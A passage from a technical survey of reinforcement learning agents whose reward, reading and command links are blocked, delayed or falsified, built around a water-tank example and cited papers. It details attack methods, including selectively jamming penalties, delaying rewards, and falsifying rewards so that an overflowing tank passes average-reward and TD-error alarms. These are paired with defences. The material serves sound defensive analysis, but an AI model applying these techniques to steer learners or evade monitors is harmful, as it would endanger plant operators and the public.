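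Hold-last gives the same result as zero-filling here. The tank reaches H only after a wait in N, which has a reward of 0, so the last reward received before the agent starts waiting in H is always 0. In general, hold-last is a poor rule for rewards because each reward belongs to one action, and the next action may have a quite different reward.

Discarding the step leaves the Q-value of waiting in H at its starting value. If the whole table starts at 0, the agent ends up with the same table as under zero-filling. If it starts at −50, the lowest value the tank can produce, the agent learns to drain in H and the attack fails. Low starting values make exploration more important, because every untried action looks worse than the first one the agent tried. The attack also fails against an agent that has already learned the correct values, since discarding keeps the entry at −9.737.

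An agent can also average the rewards it has received for each state and action, and use that average when a reward is missing. For the tank, one genuine overflow penalty before the attack is enough, because the penalty is always −5. If the blocking starts before any penalty has arrived, the agent has no average to use and must rely on what it assumes about rewards it has never seen.

### Costs, gains and the meaning of zero

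Zero-filling failed because none of the tank's rewards is positive, so zero is the best possible reward. With 5 added to every reward, zero becomes the lowest. Waiting in N then earns 5, draining earns 4 and waiting in H earns 0. The shift raises every Q-value by 50 and keeps the ranking of the actions the same. If the attacker now blocks the reward for waiting in H, zero-filling enters the correct value and the attack has no effect.

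If the attacker instead always blocks the 4 for draining in H, the agent learns to drain in N as well, so that it never reaches H. It then averages −1 a step in the original units, which is worse than −0.5 but much better than −5. In a physical plant, blocking penalties is usually more dangerous than blocking positive rewards, because it makes bad actions look good rather than good actions look bad. A designer can get the same protection without rescaling by replacing each missing reward with the lowest possible one, here −5.

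An agent that receives penalties and counts missing ones as zero also has an incentive to lose its link. If a vehicle receives only penalties, and a jammer blocks them in some area, the vehicle learns to drive there. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. The robot should not learn that spilling water is harmless when the owner is out, or that damaging a sensor is a good way to avoid negative feedback.

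Testing with random losses will not expose the problem with recording missing rewards as zero. If 30% of rewards go missing regardless of state, action and value, zero-filling multiplies every average reward by 0.7. All Q-values shrink by the same factor and the best policy stays the same, so the agent passes the test. It fails only when some actions lose more rewards than others, as happens when an attacker chooses which rewards to block.

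### When Q-learning still converges

The bias from zero-filling is easy to correct if the agent knows how often each reward gets through. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, gives this version of the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ M r / P + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The correction replaces each reward r with Mr/P, where M is 1 if the reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the probability that a reward for this state and action arrives. If the overflow penalty is −5 and half the penalties arrive, each one that arrives counts as −10 and each missing one as 0, which averages to the correct −5.

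Bleile's theorem states that the Q-values converge under four conditions. The chance that a reward arrives may depend on the observed state and the action, but not on the size of the reward. That chance must stay above some fixed positive number for every state and action (positivity). If part of the state is also missing, leaving it out must not change the expected estimate. The usual conditions on step sizes and on trying every action must also hold. Bleile only outlines the proof for missing rewards, and the simulation hides part of the state but never a reward, so the theorem has less support than the older convergence results for Q-learning.

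If an attacker blocks every overflow penalty, reweighting can't correct the estimate, because it requires positivity, meaning that each penalty has some chance of arriving. If the attacker lets one penalty in a hundred through, positivity holds, but each one that arrives is weighted by 100, so a penalty of −5 counts as −500. With a step size of 0.1, a single message lowers the Q-value by about 50, and the estimate swings widely before it settles.

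The condition on the size of the reward does not matter for the tank, where waiting in H always gives a reward of −5. Suppose instead that the reward is −10 half the time and 0 otherwise, which has the same average. An attacker who blocks only the −10s still lets half the messages through, so positivity easily holds. But every reward that arrives is 0, so the agent concludes that waiting in H has no penalty. Discarding and averaging both produce this error. The only sign of the attack is that half the messages are missing, and an agent that treats losses as random will ignore it.

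The agent must also know P. It can estimate P by counting arrivals, but an attacker can change the arrival rate faster than the estimate adjusts. If every penalty has arrived so far, the agent uses P = 1. If the attacker then starts blocking nine in ten, the average reward used in the updates for waiting in H becomes −0.5, so waiting looks slightly better than draining until the estimate catches up.

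Discarding incomplete steps is the simpler choice for most designers. It needs no estimate of P and reaches the right values under similar conditions, as long as the losses don't depend on the next state either. The weighted update, however, still learns from the state transition when the reward is missing.

### Rewards that exist but are not always seen

The monitored Markov decision process, proposed by Parisi and colleagues, drops the standard model's assumption that the agent sees every reward. The environment still produces a reward at every step, but a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and may offer the agent actions, such as asking for feedback for a small penalty. At each step the agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed". Its goal is to maximise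 all the rewards, including those it never sees.

This theory's motivating examples are absent supervisors and broken sensors, but it also applies to some attacks. A jammer who blocks rewards by a fixed rule, such as stopping every overflow penalty, fits the definition of a monitor. The theory does not cover an attacker who changes tactics, because the monitor's behaviour must follow fixed probabilities. The main convergence results also assume a truthful monitor, which either passes on the true reward or hides it, so they do not cover false data injection.

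If the agent can see every reward under some circumstances, it can learn the best policy by estimating the rewards and using the estimates in its updates. But the usual method of exploration can fail to reveal those rewards. Many algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they give untried actions a high value so that the agent tries them and corrects the value if the reward is lower than expected. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, give the example of an agent in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees the reward for a coin only if it has first pushed a button, which incurs a penalty. An optimistic agent values both coins equally, skips the button and walks to the nearer coin. Because it sees no reward, its estimate never changes, and it goes back to the small coin every time.

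The tank agent that discarded steps and started its value estimates at 0 made the same error. The highest possible value in the tank is 0, so its initial estimate for waiting in H was optimistic, and that estimate never changed.

*Beyond Optimism* replaces optimism with deliberate visits to rarely tried actions. The agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often, divides log t by N, and compares the result with a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times it has tried that pair. If the ratio exceeds the threshold, the agent travels to that state and tries the action. Otherwise it follows its current best policy. Because the logarithm grows slowly, exploration takes a shrinking share of the agent's time. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the best policy if every reward is visible in some circumstances. For example, an attacker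 who can jam the tank's rewards only during the day could not stop this agent from learning about overflows at night, provided the agent observes the time of day.

When the attacker can block a reward permanently, the agent cannot discover it by exploring. It then cannot distinguish between two tanks that differ only in the hidden reward, so it cannot know which policy is best. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent assume that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and look for the best policy under that assumption. In the tank, this gives waiting in H a reward of −5, which happens to be the true value, and the agent learns the correct policy despite the attack.

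A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about unseen rewards, may stop looking for them too early. To prevent this, Kazemipour and colleagues alternate between two planners. One assumes the minimum value for any reward the agent has never seen, and gives everything else a bonus that shrinks with experience. The other directs the agent towards rewards it has not yet observed, so that it gives up on one only after enough attempts. They prove that the agent reaches nearly worst-case-optimal behaviour after a number of mistakes that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and report faster learning than the *Beyond Optimism* method on more than 48 small benchmarks.

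On real equipment, each time the agent tries waiting in H, it loses about 4.5 in discounted reward, the gap between the two Q-values at H. An attacker who blocks the result can make the agent take this loss on every attempt the algorithm requires. An operator who knows that overflowing is dangerous should forbid it outright instead of leaving the agent to learn this by trial.

The agent also assumes the worst only about rewards it has never seen. In the variant where waiting in H gives a reward of −10 or 0, an attacker who blocks only the −10s lets the zeros through. The agent then uses the average of the rewards it has seen for waiting in H, which is 0, instead of assuming the worst.

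### Estimating unseen rewards with a neural network

These guarantees all concern tables with an entry for each state and action. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the main rules on deep Q-networks, or DQNs, which use a neural network in place of the Q-table. The agent waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first experiment, it sees its reward only if it asks for monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 a step.

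An agent with a separate network that estimates the reward learned to water well and soon stopped asking for feedback. An agent that treated missing rewards as zero never stopped asking, and one that discarded steps with missing rewards kept asking whenever it watered a plant. Both of these baselines settled on policies that were clearly worse than the best one. The useful actions here earn positive rewards, so filling in zeros makes watering without feedback look worthless, and the agent keeps asking despite the penalty for doing so. If the actions earned negative rewards instead, filling in zeros would push the agent away from feedback.

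In a second experiment, rewards arrived only in the left half of the room. The agent with a reward estimate watered plants about equally well in both halves, because the plants look much alike on both sides. A table could not do this because it cannot apply what it records about one state to another.

The same ability to generalise can be harmful. Mohammedalamen and Bowling next added cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The agent watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants, even though they had a different code in its observations. An attacker who blocks all penalties of one kind puts an agent in the same position. In the tank, a network that has learned that waiting brings no penalty in N and draining brings a penalty of 1 everywhere may well predict that waiting brings no penalty in H.

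The remedy was to train 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar cases and to differ for unfamiliar ones. To choose a policy, the program repeatedly drew ten of the networks and optimised for the average of the five lowest reward predictions, or for the single lowest. In a test with new plant types in the unmonitored half, these cautious policies watered one new type a fifth as often as the ordinary agent did, but watered familiar plants 16 to 30% more often.

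The method detects only errors on which the networks disagree. If all 500 learn that waiting carries no penalty, even the most pessimistic one will not predict a penalty for an overflow. The results also come from a simulated grid with truthful feedback, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave adversarial rewards to future work. Writing the penalty for a known hazard into the agent's software is safer than relying on an estimate.

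### Rewards that arrive late

A late reward does damage mainly when the agent credits it to the wrong action. Suppose every reward in the tank example arrives one step late and the agent credits it to its latest action. The penalty for an overflow then falls on the next action, which may be the drain that ends the overflow. In N, where the previous action was always a drain, the agent receives −1 whether it waits or drains. The immediate reward no longer depends on the action it is paired with, because the tank produced it before the agent chose that action.

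In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sarkar, Feng and colleagues studied how much harm an attacker could do by delaying rewards. Their attacker controls the scheduler, the software that sets the order in which a computer runs its tasks, and can read the agent's memory but cannot change any reward. An attacker who could delay messages on a network link would have a similar effect on what the agent receives, but would know less about the agent.

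At each step, the attacker stores the true reward in a buffer and releases one of the stored rewards, which the agent treats as the result of its latest action. Rewards not released within eight steps are lost. A second neural network, trained alongside the agent, learns which reward to release.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the attack on the video games Pong and Breakout. The agent was a Double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimated values. Without an attack, training was highly effective. With it, the agent scored close to zero in Breakout and nearly −21 in Pong, where scores range from −21 (losing every point) to 21 (winning every point). The attacker did not need a neural network, because releasing stored rewards at random or delaying every reward by eight steps did about as much harm. Doubling the limit to 16 steps made the attack only slightly worse.

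The experiment that matters most for an online learner started with a trained agent. As training continued under attack, the agent's score fell roughly exponentially, and the random attack again worked as well as the optimised one.

Steering the agent towards a chosen action was harder. The goal was to make it stand still where a well-trained player would move, and random delays achieved this only by chance. An attacker that timed the rewards to favour standing still had a considerably higher success rate in both games. An attacker who can delay rewards but not falsify them can therefore still influence which policy the agent learns.

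Dropping or delaying rewards can harm learning even when the agent uses time stamps, which seem the natural defence. Sarkar and colleagues tested a simple form of this defence in which the agent can detect rewards that arrive out of order, so the attacker can only drop rewards or delay them without changing their order. This weaker attack brought the Pong score down to nearly −20, and Breakout scores stayed far below normal.

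The defence failed because it checked only the order of the rewards. The agent can credit a reward correctly, however late it arrives, if the reward carries the number of the step that produced it and the agent keeps that step's state, action and next state until then. Authentication can protect the step number on a network link, but an attacker inside the agent's own computer may be able to attach the wrong number, which is why Sarkar and colleagues expect a full solution to need hardware support.

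The experiments used two games and one family of learners, so the exact scores do not generalize to other systems. The same mechanism affects any learner that pairs a reward with the wrong action, because that learner is training on false data.

### How much a correctly labelled delay costs

Theory gives a much milder picture when the agent knows which episode each late message belongs to. Huang and colleagues describe a result by Lancewicki and colleagues for an attacker who chooses the delay of each message. The costs and states from episode t reach the agent only at the end of episode t + dₜ, where the attacker picks dₜ. Over T episodes, the regret is of order

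√T + √D, where D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. D is the total delay. Before relying on the bound, a reader should check in the original paper which costs each message has to reveal, because Huang and colleagues' summary leaves this out.

The total delay D matters because the agent keeps playing while feedback is late. If the feedback from one episode arrives three episodes late, the agent plays three episodes with a policy that doesn't take it into account. Let η be the largest change that one episode's feedback can make to the policy. Each of those episodes then loses at most about η, so the loss over the whole run is at most about ηD.

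The agent can limit this loss by making η small, but it then learns more slowly. In a rough version of the standard argument, moving from the initial policy to a good one costs about 1/η, and overreacting to individual episodes costs about ηT. Adding the loss from delay gives

1/η + ηT + ηD

which is smallest when η = 1/√(T + D). The regret is then about 2√(T + D), the same order as √T + √D. An agent that expects delays should therefore use a smaller step size, the opposite of trying to catch up by learning faster.

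For T = 10,000 episodes without delay, √(T + D) is 100. If every message arrives three episodes late, the total delay D is 30,000 and √(T + D) rises to 200. Delaying one message in ten by thirty episodes gives the same D, so an attacker cannot raise this bound by concentrating the same total delay on fewer messages.

A blocked message counts as delayed until the end of the run. If the attacker blocks even 1% of the messages throughout a run of T episodes, the total delay D is about 0.005T². Its square root is about 0.07T, which grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks.

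## When commands are blocked

An agent can tell when a reading or reward fails to arrive, but it can detect that a command it sent was blocked only if the equipment reports back or behaves unexpectedly. Blocking leaves the equipment uncontrolled until a command gets through. The agent may also record the result under a command that the equipment never carried out. A fixed controller avoids this second problem because it does not learn from such records.

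### What the agent learns from a lost command

In the tank example, suppose an attacker blocks a fraction q of the "drain" commands that the agent sends at the high level (H), while readings and rewards still arrive. Each time a command is blocked, the valve stays shut, the tank overflows, and the agent records a reward of −5 for draining. A valve that repeats its last command when no new one arrives does no better than one that shuts, because the last command before the tank reached H was to wait.

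The losses lower the value of draining in H, and therefore also the value of waiting in N, which leads to H. Draining in N forever is worth −10. Waiting in N is worth 0.9V(H), so it loses its advantage once V(H) falls to −10/0.9 = −11.11. At that point V(N) is −10. A drain command that reaches the valve is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, and one that doesn't is worth −5 + 0.9 × (−11.11) = −15. Averaging the two gives

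V(H) = −10(1 − q) − 15q = −10 − 5q

which equals −11.11 when q = 2/9. If more than two in nine of these commands disappear unnoticed, the learner comes to prefer draining in N at all times. The threshold stays the same if the attacker also blocks drain commands in N, because at the threshold both actions in N are worth the same.

Draining in N is the better policy while the attack lasts. With 30% of the commands blocked, it keeps the tank away from H and averages −1 a step, whereas waiting in N and draining in H averages −1.29. The agent's Q-values are correct for the tank with a jammed link but wrong for the tank alone, which matters once the attacker leaves. If the agent explores during the attack, the entry for waiting in N settles at about −10.48, below −10, the lowest value the entry for draining there can reach. If the agent has stopped exploring by the time the attacker leaves, it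 keeps draining in N for good and loses twice as much reward as necessary, because it no longer visits H, where its commands were blocked.

One long outage can instead teach a trained agent to stop draining at H, even though all the readings and rewards it receives are true. If an agent with a step size of 0.1 is at H when its commands stop getting through, it keeps sending "drain", and each failure lowers the entry for draining in H by 0.40 to 0.45. After eleven failures the entry is −9.945, below the −9.737 for waiting, so the agent stops trying to drain. If the link recovers at that moment, the tank overflows once more because the agent chooses to wait. The low value of H then lowers the entry for waiting in N, and on its third visit to N after the outage the agent drains there too.

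### Reports from the equipment

To fix this, the valve can report which command it carried out. The agent can then record the −5 under waiting in H, and its table stays correct however many commands the attacker blocks.

A correct table is not enough, though, if the losses continue. At a 30% loss rate, an agent that knows the true values of the tank will alternate between waiting and draining, for an average of −1.29, whereas draining in N would average −1. The agent also needs a separate estimate of the loss rate q, which it can get by counting the reports. It can then plan using the value of sending "drain" in H, which is (1 − q) times the value of draining plus q times the value of waiting. When the attack ends, the agent only has to update its estimate of q, not relearn the tank.

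Control engineers have measured how much such reports help controllers that do not learn. *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (2019) proves that optimal control of a linear system performs worse when the plant does not acknowledge commands. The acknowledgement only informs the controller. The sender does not resend a lost command, because by then the plant needs a different one.

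A missing acknowledgement is ambiguous, since the link may have lost either the command or the reply. Treating a command as lost when it arrived gives the learner another false record, so it is safer to discard the step. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* describes a tidier arrangement, in which a device at the plant stores a list of upcoming commands. When no new packet arrives, the device uses the next command on the list, or repeats the last one if the list has run out. Every observation it sends to the agent includes the contents of the list, the delay of the packet that supplied it and the number of steps since then, so the agent never receives the state without a record of what the plant is doing. The design is for unreliable networks, and an attacker who can forge messages could also falsify these reports, so they need the same authentication as the readings.

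### How long equipment can run without commands

The first kind of harm depends on how quickly the equipment drifts from its intended state without correction. An outage costs money if a tank is filling slowly, while a drone may crash within a second or two. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of blocked intervals needed to cause a crash. Defenders can use this bound to estimate how long a system can go without contact.

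The bound uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from its resting state. It is zero at rest and grows with the square of the distance. Three quantities enter the bound:

- V₀ is the value of V when the outage begins.
- V_crit is the lowest value of V at the edge of the unsafe region, for example where a pendulum has tilted too far to recover.
- G is the largest factor by which the distance from rest can grow in one control interval while the actuator holds its last command.

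Because V is a squared distance, it grows by a factor of at most G² in each blocked interval. After N blocked intervals it is at most V₀G²ᴺ, and a crash is possible only if this reaches V_crit. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(V_crit / V₀) / (2 ln G), rounded up.

Spreading out the blocked intervals does not lower this number, as long as the controller reduces V whenever a command gets through. For the simulated pendulum, ln(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29 and G is 1.22, so ln G is 0.199. The bound is therefore 3.29/(2 × 0.199) = 8.3, which rounds up to 9 intervals. Each interval lasts 0.05 seconds, so the pendulum should survive any outage shorter than 0.45 seconds.

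Haroon and colleagues compared the bound with simulations of three plants under a conventional controller that sends a command in every interval. They looked for the shortest unbroken outage that crashed at least 95 of 100 test runs. They also used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to decide when to block commands.

| Plant | G | ln(V_crit/V₀) | Predicted minimum | Measured, one unbroken outage | Learned adversary, average |
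|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.22 | 3.29 | 9 (0.45 s) | 30 (1.50 s) | 22.7 (1.14 s) |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 1.23 | 1.02 | 3 (0.12 s) | 30 (1.20 s) | 21.9 (0.88 s) |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 1.26 | 2.21 | 5 (0.20 s) | more than 80 (3.20 s) | 18.9 (0.76 s) |

The measured outages are at least 3.3 times the predicted minimum, mainly because the two are defined differently. The predicted minimum assumes that the system starts in the direction in which errors grow fastest and that they keep growing at that rate. The measured outages are those needed to crash nearly every run from ordinary starting positions. The theorem also uses a linear approximation of each plant, while the simulations use the full nonlinear equations. The experiment does not separate the effect of this approximation from the rest.

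A test with one long outage is not enough, because a learned adversary crashed the drone with much less blocking. An unbroken outage of 80 intervals, or 3.2 seconds, crashed the drone in 91% of runs. The learned adversary crashed it in every run, blocking 19 intervals on average and no more than 31 in 95% of the crashes. It usually split the outage into more than one block. On the pendulum and the cart, the adversary did no better than an unbroken outage, possibly because those plants can fail in only one way, whereas the drone can tilt too far or leave its permitted area in two directions.

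On each plant, the adversary was also tested against three learned controllers that save bandwidth by choosing how long each command should last. It caused a crash in every run for all twelve combinations of plant and controller. With the conventional controller, a simple periodic jammer crashed the pendulum in only 3% of runs and the cart in none. Sending fewer commands can leave less margin when some of them are blocked. On the cart, the learned controllers failed after an average of 0.32 to 0.55 seconds of blocking, compared with 0.88 seconds for the conventional one, although one of the three also failed in 31% of runs without any attack.

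The predicted minimum is therefore a better starting point than the measured outage for setting a limit on time without contact, but it depends on V₀. The table's V₀ is an average over starting positions, so some runs start farther from rest. If the pendulum is twice as far from rest as assumed, V₀ is four times as large and the predicted minimum drops from 9 intervals to 5. A designer should use the largest V at which an outage might begin. Tighter control beforehand helps only modestly, since halving the distance raises the predicted minimum from 9 intervals to 12.

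The other assumption is that the actuator holds the command suited to the resting state. If the outage begins in the middle of a manoeuvre, the actuator may keep applying a strong push instead, and the plant could fail sooner than the bound predicts. Haroon and colleagues rely on the experimental margin to cover this effect. Setting the actuator to a neutral command after a short silence would bring the plant closer to the theorem's conditions, and a local controller can take over before the outage reaches the limit.

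### Limits on how often and how long an attacker blocks

A single outage is only part of the problem. A system may survive each outage but have too little time to recover before the next. To analyse this, networked control theory limits an attacker's outages in two ways over a period of t seconds:

number of outages ≤ η + t/τ_D

total time in outage ≤ κ + t/T

The limit on DoS frequency allows outages to begin at most once every τ_D seconds on average in the long run, with η allowing for a few in quick succession. The limit on DoS duration allows outages to take up at most a fraction 1/T of the time, plus κ seconds. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) used the duration limit, and *Characterization of full-scale denial-of-service* (2023) credits De Persis and Tesi with later limiting both frequency and duration. Neither limit fixes when the outages occur,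 so the results cover an attacker who chooses the timing, unlike theorems about random loss.

The duration limit allows much longer outages if it applies only to the time since the start than if it applies to every period. Suppose T is 5 and κ is 2 seconds. If the limit applies to every period, an outage of length L must satisfy L ≤ 2 + L/5, so no single outage can exceed 2.5 seconds. If it applies only from the start, an attacker who stays quiet for 1,000 seconds can then block commands for 252 seconds without breaking the limit. De Persis and Tesi count from the start. Their theorem still holds because, in a model without disturbances, the system has almost come to rest by the time a long outage begins. Real equipment never quite settles, so a threat description should apply the limit to every period.

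*Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service* (2020) justifies such limits on the grounds that defenders' mitigation techniques keep outages short and infrequent. The constants therefore depend on the defended link as much as on the attacker, and an engineer has to establish them for each link.

De Persis and Tesi start with a linear plant and a controller that works when communication is normal. Let λ be the rate at which the controller shrinks a deviation, and ρ the rate at which the deviation grows during an outage. Leaving out corrections for overshoot and for the time between updates, the system stays stable if outages take up less than

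λ / (λ + ρ)

of the time. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 per second, it tolerates outages for up to two thirds of the time. The sensor sends a new reading when the state has drifted too far from the last one delivered. If no acknowledgement comes back, it infers an outage and keeps trying, so that control resumes as soon as the link does. *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2014), also by De Persis and Tesi, extends the analysis to nonlinear plants. Engineers can design the controller by any method they like, but they need a model of the plant to calculate the rates, which a learning agent usually lacks.

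### Learning a controller for a given amount of outage

In *Resilient control under denial-of-service and uncertainty*, Gao, Jiang and Chai (2024) fix the share of time that the attacker can block and have the agent learn a controller that tolerates that much blocking. The agent learns without being given the plant's equations, using adaptive dynamic programming, a family of reinforcement learning methods that control engineers developed for systems that change continuously. The plant is linear, and the controller must make it follow a reference signal despite disturbances.

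The agent first collects data by adding a small varying signal to its commands and measuring how the plant responds. It uses only intervals in which communication works throughout. This rule prevents the error in the tank example, where the agent attributed an overflow to a command that never arrived. If the agent included data from unnoticed outages in which a random 20% of its commands had no effect, it would estimate each command at 80% of its real strength. A controller that used this estimate to cancel a deviation would push 1.25 times as hard as it should.

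Next the agent estimates how fast the plant diverges without control. It tries a rate λ⁺ and checks whether every deviation grows more slowly than e^(λ⁺t), which it can do without knowing the plant's equations. For any candidate V = xᵀPx, where x is the state, the change in V over an interval depends linearly on the unknown quantities, and the agent can calculate everything else from its recorded states and commands. With enough intervals, it can solve the resulting linear equations for the matrix P. If the solution is unique and V is positive for every nonzero x, λ⁺ is high enough. Otherwise the agent raises λ⁺ and tries again.

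The same estimate gives a limit on time without contact, because V grows by a factor of at most e^(2λ⁺t) during an outage of length t. If λ⁺ is 0.5 per second and V_crit is 20 times V₀, V takes at least ln 20/(2 × 0.5) ≈ 3 seconds to reach V_crit. A learner can therefore obtain a version of the minimum-outage bound from its own data.

The agent then chooses a convergence rate λ⁻ for periods of normal communication that outweighs the divergence. Suppose outages take up 20% of the time and the divergence rate is 0.5. In ten seconds, a deviation grows for two seconds, by a factor of e^(0.5 × 2) = e. To cancel this, it has to shrink by the same factor in the remaining eight seconds, which requires a rate of 1/8 = 0.125. Any faster rate makes the deviation die out. In general the requirement is

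λ⁻ > λ⁺ / (T − 1)

where 1/T is the share of time in outage. This is De Persis and Tesi's condition solved for the convergence rate.

Gao and colleagues use twice this minimum, 2λ⁺/(T − 1), or 0.25 in the example. The proof needs the extra margin because it measures deviations with one function during outages and another during normal communication, and switching between them can make the measured deviation jump even though the plant has not moved. Half of the convergence offsets growth during outages, and the other half offsets these jumps if they are far enough apart. The theorem therefore also requires τ_D to exceed a value that the agent can calculate from what it has learned. An engineer applying the theorem should count the start and end of an outage separately, because the proof allows for a jump at each.

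The last step is to learn the controller by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The agent looks for the controller with the lowest total cost

∫ e^(2λ⁻t) (x̃ᵀQx̃ + ũ²) dt

where x̃ and ũ are the deviations of the state and the command from their ideal course, and Q sets the importance of each part of the state. In Q-learning the discount factor makes later rewards count for less, but here later deviations count for more. The total stays finite only if the deviations shrink faster than e^(−λ⁻t), so minimising it forces the controller to converge at the chosen rate. The agent starts with a controller that already meets this requirement, solves linear equations for its cost, derives a better controller from the solution, and repeats until the cost hardly changes. It reuses the same data in every round, so it does not have to try out the intermediate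 controllers on the plant.

During an outage, the actuator applies only the part of the command that depends on the reference and the disturbances, without state feedback. If the attacker blocks commands rather than readings, a device at the plant has to generate this part, so it needs access to the reference and the disturbances. The theorem does not cover a plant that keeps applying the last command it received.

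### The cruise-control test and its assumptions

Gao and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The state consisted of the distance error, the speed error and the car's acceleration. The agent collected data for two seconds, and policy iteration converged after 19 rounds. The three learned feedback gains were within about 2% of the optimal values, which the researchers calculated from the true equations.

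The attacker could block communication for up to half the time, with outages starting about once a second. The learned controller kept the distance error smaller than two alternatives did. One ignored outages. The other used the true model to predict the state during outages, but it could only keep the error within limits, not bring it to zero.

The guarantee did not apply to this test, because the theorem requires τ_D to be at least 14.59 seconds and the simulation used 1 second. The theorem is thus very conservative for this car, but the good result at the higher frequency comes from a simulated attack pattern and does not show that the controller would withstand the worst pattern within the same limits. The controller also stayed fixed after the first two seconds, so the simulation did not test an agent that keeps learning during an attack.

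The method depends on several assumptions that an assessor can check:

- The plant is linear, or close enough to linear over the range in which it operates. The number of state variables is known, and sensors measure all of them.
- The data are rich enough to determine all the unknowns. The cruise-control problem has 18, so a car that drives steadily without any added variation would not provide enough information.
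- The agent notices every outage, so that none gets into the data. Gao and colleagues leave this to a separate attack detector.
- The agent has a suitable controller to start with. If it doesn't, they suggest beginning with a different algorithm, value iteration, and switching to policy iteration later. *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* (2026) addresses the same requirement.

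The theorem allows outages to take up any share of the time below 100%, but the required convergence rate rises steeply as that share grows. With a divergence rate of 0.5, Gao and colleagues' formula gives 0.25 when outages take up 20% of the time and 4 when they take up 80%. Faster convergence requires stronger commands. A linear model puts no limit on their strength, but the guarantee no longer holds once a real motor or brake reaches its limit.

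### Unknown loss rates and nonlinear plants

There is still little research on learning a controller under attack. *Data-driven control of network systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that design controllers from data instead of a model, and describes security in this setting as still being explored. Most of these methods use data from experiments run in advance, so a later attack can disturb the plant but not the learning.

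*Learning Control for LQR with Unknown Packet Loss Rate* (2025) considers a linear plant that receives no input whenever the link loses a command. The best controller depends on the loss rate, so the agent estimates this rate from a finite number of test transmissions and then treats the estimate as correct. The loss rate has to stay below a critical value. In the simplest case, where one delivered command can cancel the whole deviation, this value is the same as for lost readings in the Kalman filter example. The method assumes random losses at a constant rate, but an attacker could leave the test transmissions alone and start blocking commands once the agent has settled on its estimate.

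*Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) adds an identifier to the usual actor, which chooses commands, and critic, which evaluates them. The identifier learns to predict the behaviour of a nonlinear plant whose equations are unknown, and fills in data lost on the way from the sensors or to the actuators. Here too the losses are random.

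Purves and Liò (2026) point out in *CALF* that agents that use large neural networks have no comparable stability theorem. They instead include the communication network's faults in training. Software between the agent and the simulated environment delays or drops messages in both directions, for example with an average delay of 30 milliseconds and a 2% loss rate to imitate ordinary Wi-Fi. Policies trained without such faults lost 40–80% of their performance on realistic networks. Training with faults reduced this performance gap by a factor of about four when balancing a pole on a cart and about three on a grid navigation task. Varying delays and lost messages did more damage than a constant delay, so training with a fixed delay alone is poor preparation.

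Purves and Liò did not test deliberate attacks, and a 2% random loss rate rarely produces a long outage. The pendulum could crash only after at least nine blocked intervals, and at that loss rate the chance of losing nine particular messages in a row is about one in two million billion. An agent that has to withstand jamming therefore needs training and testing with outages as long as its threat description allows.

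## When rewards are falsified

An attacker who can alter reward messages can control what the agent learns much more precisely than one who can only block them, because the attacker chooses the reward the agent records for each action.

If a faulty link adds a random amount to each reward, positive as often as negative, the errors average out and mostly slow learning down, because the agent needs more data to reach the same policy. Errors that always go in the same direction bias what the agent learns. If it receives the same false reward every time it takes a particular action, none of its data contradicts that reward, and more experience only brings its estimate closer to the false value.

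### An overflowing tank with a normal average reward

Suppose an attacker changes one of the tank's four rewards, so that the agent receives −0.5 instead of −5 whenever it waits at the high level (H). The table compares the Q-values the agent would learn from the true rewards with those it learns from the falsified ones.

| State | Action | Reward received | Correct Q-value | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
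| N | wait | 0 | −4.737 | −4.5 |
| N | drain | −1 | −5.263 | −5.05 |
| H | drain | −1 | −5.263 | −5.05 |
| H | wait | −0.5 | −9.737 | −5 |

The agent now waits at both levels, so the tank fills and then overflows at every step. The real reward is −5 a step, but the logged reward is −0.5, the same as the average for a well-run tank. An alarm on the average reward would not go off. Nor would an alarm on the temporal-difference error, because −0.5 + 0.9 × (−5) is −5, which matches the table. An operator might notice that the reward never varies, whereas a healthy tank alternates between 0 and −1. The attacker could avoid this by sending 0 and −1 at random with equal probability. The level readings would still reveal the attack, since they are H at every step.

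Huang and Zhu prove that Q-learning converges under false rewards like these if the rewards stay within fixed limits and the same state, action and next state always produce the same false value. They use "stealthy" to mean that the false values are consistent in this way, whether or not a monitor could detect the attack. The agent learns the same Q-table it would have learned if the false rewards were real, so a settled learning curve is not evidence that the rewards were true. Inconsistent false values may keep the estimates from settling.

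### How large the false reward must be

Huang and Zhu also give an exact test of whether a set of false rewards produces a given target policy. Let V†(s) be the value of state s under the target policy, calculated with the false rewards r̃. The agent learns the target policy if and only if

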